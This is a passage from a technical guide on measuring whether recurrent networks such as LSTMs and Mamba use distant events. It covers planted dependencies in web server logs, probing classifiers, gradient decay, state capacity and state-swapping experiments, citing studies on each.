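The short-pattern predictor and the one with imperfect memory have the same overall accuracy, although they work differently. A correct answer could come from either the pattern or the first event when the two agree, but they require different answers in a conflict case.

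A network may also use both sources. If it follows the first event in a fraction *r* of sequences and the pattern in the rest, then

accuracy on conflict cases = r

overall accuracy = 0.9 + 0.1r

With *r* = 0.5, overall accuracy is 95%, which looks close to perfect, but accuracy on conflict cases is only 50%.

A network can score 0% on conflict cases and still use the first event. Suppose its state retains a trace of that event that is right 80% of the time. In a conflict case where the trace is right, it favours the correct answer by 4 to 1, while the pattern favours the wrong one by 9 to 1. The best prediction still follows the pattern, but with a confidence of 9/13, or 0.69, compared with 0.90 from the pattern alone. The experimenter should therefore record probabilities as well as accuracy, and run each test sequence twice, once starting with A and once with B, to see how much the probabilities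 change.

### How often the short pattern occurs in training

An experimenter can test whether frequent short patterns stop a network from learning the distant rule by varying how many training sequences contain a short pattern. In the remaining sequences, the events between the first event and the answer are random, so only the first event helps predict the answer.

| Training sequences with a short pattern | Best accuracy from the last three events | Accuracy left to gain from the first event | Loss left to save (bits) |
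|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 points | 1.00 |
| 50% | 70% | 30 points | 0.73 |
| 100% | 90% | 10 points | 0.47 |

All the networks should be tested on the same sequences, including many conflict cases. If accuracy on these cases falls as the pattern becomes more common in training, the pattern is probably crowding out the distant rule. The reliability of the pattern can vary too. At 100% reliability, the training data contain no conflict cases, so both rules fit the data perfectly. The test then shows which rule the network tends to learn, not whether it can learn the distant one.

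In a related experiment, Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, planted 1,000 instances of a rule in a million tokens of random data. The rule was that a closing symbol always came a fixed number of tokens after an opening symbol. In one training set, the filler between the two symbols was random. In the other, it was one of 100 fixed phrases, each of which also occurred 1,000 times elsewhere in the data.

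The LSTMs trained with familiar phrases learned to predict the closing symbol faster, but unlike those trained on random fillers, they never learned to predict it after new fillers. Each phrase appeared only 10 times inside the rule and 1,000 times outside it, so the phrase alone was a poor clue, and the network must have relied on the opening symbol and the phrase together. When Saphra and Lopez isolated the opening symbol's contribution, they found that it still favored the closing symbol when the filler was new, so the network had learned the connection between the two symbols.

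They warn that predictable text in natural language may not have the same effect as phrases that a network has simply memorised.

### What success on an artificial task leaves open

If a network succeeds on a planted dependency, networks of that design can learn to carry information forward from a distant event. One trained on natural sequences may still not have learned to do this.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* gives direct evidence of this gap. It tested a DeltaNet language model trained on 15 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The model read a passage and then predicted it again, receiving the correct earlier tokens at each step. With passages of 2,048 tokens, it predicted 56% of the tokens correctly, compared with 95% for a similar transformer. With 4,096 tokens, it did hardly better than the 50% it achieved without having seen the passage. At that length, the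 passage and its copy were together longer than the sequences used in training, which may have contributed to the poor result.

After further training on copying, the same model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. The size of its state had not changed, so lack of capacity can't have caused the earlier failure. The model probably hadn't learned to recall because recall rarely helps to predict natural text. Only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same text. Training on copying also reduced accuracy on passages the model had not seen before, from 49% to 22%.

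### Planting a dependency in a real log

An experimenter can narrow the gap by planting a dependency in real data, where it has to compete with all the natural short patterns. For the web server logs, this could work as follows:

1. Choose a small random share of machines, and stretches of their logs that contain none of A, B, S or W.
2. Toss a coin and insert A or B at the start of each stretch.
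3. Leave the next *d* real alerts unchanged, with *d* varying between, say, 10 and 200.
4. Insert L T, followed by S if the coin chose A and W if it chose B.
5. Train the network on the whole log in the usual way, keeping some of the altered machines for testing.
6. Score the prediction after each inserted L T, separately for each range of distances.

The coin toss ensures that nothing else in the log is related to the answer, and putting L T before either exploit removes any clue from the most recent events. A counting model that sees only the events after the probe should choose the right exploit about half the time. If it does better, the insertion has left a clue. Guessing on 1,000 test cases gives an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

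The experimenter can add conflict cases by replacing L T with the two patterns from the earlier example. The share of altered machines should be close to the frequency of the attacks of interest, because a network may learn a rule that occurs in 10% of sequences but miss the same rule when it occurs in only 0.1%.

A high share of planted dependencies could also teach the network under test to use distant events more than it would if trained on the original log. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, a similar change to the training text, repeating sentences at a rate of 10%, raised recurrent models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 11 percentage points.

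Changing only the test data leaves the trained network unchanged. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) describes pasting a copy of the upcoming passage at different points in the earlier text given to trained transformers. Such a test can only measure copying, because the network has had no chance to learn a new rule.

Planted rules are also more regular than natural ones, since A always leads to S. The experimenter can make them more realistic by letting S follow A only 80% of the time, or by adding stray probes that the network must ignore. If a network still fails at a given distance and frequency after several training runs with different learning rates, it probably hasn't learned natural dependencies that are equally distant and rare.

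## Examining what the recurrent state keeps

With truncation, perturbation and artificial sequences, an experimenter changes a network's input and measures its predictions. An experimenter can also examine the recurrent state that connects the input to the prediction. As Buitrago Ruiz and Gu point out, the output depends on the past only through this state, so if the state holds no trace of the probe when L and T arrive, the probe cannot affect the prediction.

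Researchers examine the state in three main ways. They train a small classifier to recover an earlier event from it, measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in earlier inputs, or swap the states of two sequences. Before these methods became common, researchers looked for patterns in individual cells.

### LSTM cells that track quotes and brackets

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell switched on inside quotation marks, and others inside brackets or comments. Another started high on each new line and fell with every character, effectively measuring the line's length. The quote cell held its value for about 230 characters, although training passed errors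 back through only 100 characters.

They also compared the LSTMs with smoothed n-gram models. On *War and Peace*, the best LSTM had a loss of 1.082, against 1.195 for an n-gram model that used the last 20 characters. As with Tiresias, part of that difference could come from the LSTM making better use of the same 20 characters.

Closing braces in the Linux code are more informative, because each one matches an opening brace that can be hundreds of characters earlier. When the two braces were at most 20 characters apart, the LSTM gave the closing brace only a slightly higher probability than the 20-character model did. The LSTM's advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The LSTM was therefore using text from more than 20 characters back, though not necessarily the opening brace itself, since the indentation of earlier lines also shows that a block is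 open.

The best LSTM trained on *War and Peace* often missed short patterns. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever the LSTM gave the correct character a probability below 0.5, which happened for about 140,000 of 330,000 test characters. For 18% of these errors, at least one of nine n-gram models, using between one and nine preceding characters, gave the correct character a probability above 0.5. The 18% is a generous estimate of what n-gram models get right, because only one of the nine had to succeed.

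An LSTM with 1/26 as many weights as a larger one made 44,000 more errors, and n-gram models avoided 36,000 of those. The larger LSTM did better mainly because it had learned more short patterns, although some of its cells tracked long ones.

### Recovering an earlier event with a classifier

Looking at single cells misses information that is spread over many of them. A classifier can combine the whole state:

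1. Run the trained network, with its weights fixed, on many sequences that contain either A or B.
2. Save the state a set number of events after the probe.
3. Train a simple classifier, usually one that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, to tell A from B.
4. Measure its accuracy on new sequences, and repeat at other distances.

*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017) describes this method for recurrent networks. The method needs a control, because the classifier can infer an earlier event from recent ones. If attackers who send A usually send a certain alert soon afterwards, the classifier can identify A from a state that holds only that alert. A second classifier that sees only the last *k* events shows how much of the accuracy comes from recent events.

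Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied the method to an LSTM language model. In English, a verb has to agree with its subject ("the dog chases"), even if several words separate them. The classifiers predicted from the state whether the verb should be singular or plural. Classifiers using the second layer's cells were right for 91% of sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form the higher probability, and 65% of those where it gave the wrong form the higher probability.

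A classifier trained on the recurrent state at the sentence's subject did poorly when applied a few words later, although new classifiers trained at those later words did well. The network had kept the information but represented it differently. An experimenter who used one classifier at every distance could mistake this change for forgetting.

To test whether the LSTM used this information, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted its state after the subject to move the classifier's answer closer to the correct one. The LSTM then ranked the correct verb above the incorrect one in 85.4% of natural sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of nonsense versions, up from 70.7%. The first gain is only three of 41 sentences, so the second, 18 of 369, is firmer evidence that the LSTM uses some of what the classifier detects.

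Without such an intervention, a successful classifier does not show that the network uses the event. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a counterexample. A network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes i + j, i + j + k, and k, but its output uses only i + j + k. A classifier can recover k perfectly from the value that holds k alone, yet changing that value has no effect on the output. Similarly, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a classifier recovered the correct answer 74% of the time on questions that a language model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% for guessing.

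Another common check is to delete the direction in the network's activations that the classifier, or "probe", relies on and see whether the network's accuracy falls. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion usually leaves the information in place. Jiang trained LSTMs, GRUs, Mambas and transformers on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In one Mamba, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the deletion, and a new one trained afterwards was 98.8% accurate.

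Jiang then deleted one direction after another, training a new classifier each time, until the classifier did no better than guessing or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. On two tracking tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion removed 78–98% of the networks' advantage over guessing in nine of ten combinations of task and design, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

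In one Mamba model, 23 deletions reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance but did not affect the network's accuracy. The network's predictions therefore did not depend on the information in the form that the classifier detected.

A classifier can also miss information that the recurrent state contains. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes GRUs that store each token at a scale that depends on its position. A classifier that uses a weighted sum of the state can miss tokens stored this way.

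### Why the influence of an event fades

The gradient measures how much a small change in an earlier input would change the output. For the input x_s at step s and an output score z_t at a later step t, the chain rule gives

∂z_t/∂x_s = ∂z_t/∂h_t × ∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} × … × ∂h_{s+1}/∂h_s × ∂h_s/∂x_s

Software computes this automatically by working backwards from the score. The experimenter records its size for each earlier event and averages over many predictions.

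The middle of the formula contains one derivative for every step between the two events. If the state is a single number and each derivative is 0.9, their product after 50 steps is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, the same as for a forget gate held at 0.9. In a larger state the derivatives are matrices. If each matrix shrinks any change to at most 0.9 times its size, at most about 0.5% of the change remains after 50 steps. *KDA+* (2026) traces the link between these products and long-range learning to 1994 work by Bengio and colleagues.

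Gates keep the derivatives close to one. In an LSTM, the derivative of the cell state c_t with respect to c_{t−1} is the forget gate, ignoring indirect effects through the other gates. In Mamba, the corresponding derivative is exp(−aΔ), the share of a stored value that survives a step, and it stays close to one while Δ is near zero. But *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) notes that these derivatives must stay below one on average to keep the state from growing without limit, so some fading is unavoidable.

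Wang and colleagues, who ran the noisy-image experiment described earlier, prove that an earlier input's influence in such models falls at least exponentially with distance. They also measured this influence in Mamba models of several sizes. Its logarithm fell linearly with distance both before and during training, so the decay does not come only from the training text.

Exponential decay can be extremely slow. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined eight heads, which are parallel parts of the state, in one layer of Mamba-2. Three retained more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after about 8,000 tokens, or a factor of about 0.9999996 per step. An average over the network can therefore show rapid decay even though a few parts of the state lose almost no information. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that Mamba recalled the first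 and last items of a list better than those in the middle, and linked this to a small set of long-lasting channels.

Average gradients, like average losses, can hide rare but decisive dependence. Suppose the probe has an influence of 1 on one prediction in a hundred and none on the rest, while the latest event has an influence of 0.02 on every prediction. The averages are 0.01 and 0.02, so the probe looks half as important, although it decides the predictions that matter most. Reporting the largest influences alongside the averages would reveal this.

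An event can have a small gradient and still be important, even for a single prediction. Suppose a cell stores tanh(5x), where x is 1 for A and −1 for B. The slope at A is only 0.0009, yet replacing A with B changes the stored value from almost 1 to almost −1. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, and replacing one event with another is a large change, so the experimenter should also test the replacement directly.

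### How much a Mamba state can hold

Chen and colleagues describe Mamba-2's state as a weighted sum of everything it has read:

state = Σ_i (share of event i still retained) × (what event i added)

Reading one event back from this sum also picks up parts of the others. The interference grows as the state fills, so a network that retains too much can lose even recent events. Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens almost always found a five-digit number in texts up to that length, except for the smallest model. Beyond 16,000 tokens, they did badly or failed completely, even when the number was near the end.

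Making the models forget slightly faster, without retraining, reduced their loss on long texts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training sequences had been too short to fill the state, so the models had never needed to learn to forget. The training length a model needed to learn to forget grew in proportion to the size of its state.

The longest text in which a model could find the number grew much faster, exponentially with state size. After further training, a Mamba-2 with 370 million parameters found the number with near-perfect accuracy in text 256,000 tokens long. The surrounding text was repetitive, so the model had little else to remember.

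Ordinary text fills the state much sooner. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained one Mamba model to reconstruct texts from the state of another, whose weights stayed fixed. For the 130-million-parameter model, the F1 score, which measures overlap between the original and the reconstruction, was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. These scores may overstate what the state holds, because the reconstructing model is a language model and can predict missing words, or understate it if that model did not learn to decode the state well.

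The reconstructions omitted numbers most often. In news text, they left out 51% of numbers with the smallest model and 23% with the largest. Hossain and colleagues found that Mamba tended to lose the kinds of token that were rare in its training data, so a model trained to predict rare attacks may lose the events that matter most. They also report that early tokens were lost up to six times as often as late ones, although a figure caption in the paper states the opposite.

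The state can also fail to keep a distant event when it has plenty of room. *Beyond State Capacity* gave Mamba-2 models a person's name, followed by a phone book, and tested whether they could find that person's number. The models needed to keep only one number but often failed to. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on long phone books.

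The researchers then ran the model without this word but gave the ten digits the gate values (Δ) they had received when the word was present. Accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the word, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level reached without the word. This suggests that, without the word, the model failed to store the number properly when first reading it. If a classifier or gradient shows little trace of an event many steps later, that result alone cannot distinguish this failure from gradual forgetting.

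### Exchanging the states of two sequences

Suppose machine 1 has produced A N N and machine 2 has produced B N N, and both produce L T next. The experimenter saves the model's recurrent state from each run just before L, replaces the state in machine 1's run with the one from machine 2's, feeds in L T and records the prediction.

If the experimenter exchanges the whole state, the network must make exactly the prediction it makes for machine 2, because nothing else carries the past. This gives the same result as the matched swap of input histories. Exchanging only part of the state, such as one layer, shows which part carries the difference. These results are invented:

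| State before L T | Probability of S |
|---|---|
| Machine 1's | 0.80 |
| Machine 2's | 0.20 |
| Machine 1's, with the second layer from machine 2 | 0.35 |

The second layer carries (0.80 − 0.35)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 75%, of the difference. In an LSTM, exchanging the whole state means exchanging both h and c. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, limits the exchange to one time step, because ordinary tools would repeat it at every event. Copying a state back into its own run is a useful check for mistakes, since it should change nothing.

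Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs and LSTMs to read up to 20 tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. If a network keeps a count in its state, moving only the count from one run to another should change how many responses it produces. In one LSTM, the values of two cells visibly tracked the count, but exchanging those values between runs produced the right number of responses in only 40% of trials.

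Grant and colleagues then learned a mapping that separates the count from the rest of the state, and exchanged only the count. On one version of the task, this exchange worked in more than 95% of trials with GRUs. But the same kind of mapping worked equally well for a different explanation, in which the network keeps two separate counts. The exchange shows that the state contains enough information to control the responses, but it doesn't show which procedure the network follows.

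Information that is easy to read from the state may be hard to change. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) used average gradients to translate the states of Mamba models into words. Earlier content often remained readable, but swapping two concepts' directions redirected the models' answers only to a limited and variable extent.

A successful exchange is causal evidence only for the pairs tried. In one of Grant and colleagues' tests, exchanges succeeded less often when the counts were large or far apart, so testing only small, similar counts would have given too favourable a result. A test can also miss a real effect. If the state matters for one pair in a hundred, a random sample of 50 pairs has about a 60% chance of including no such pair. The pairs therefore need to differ in the probe, as with the matched swap, and should include the rare attacks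 for which the state matters.
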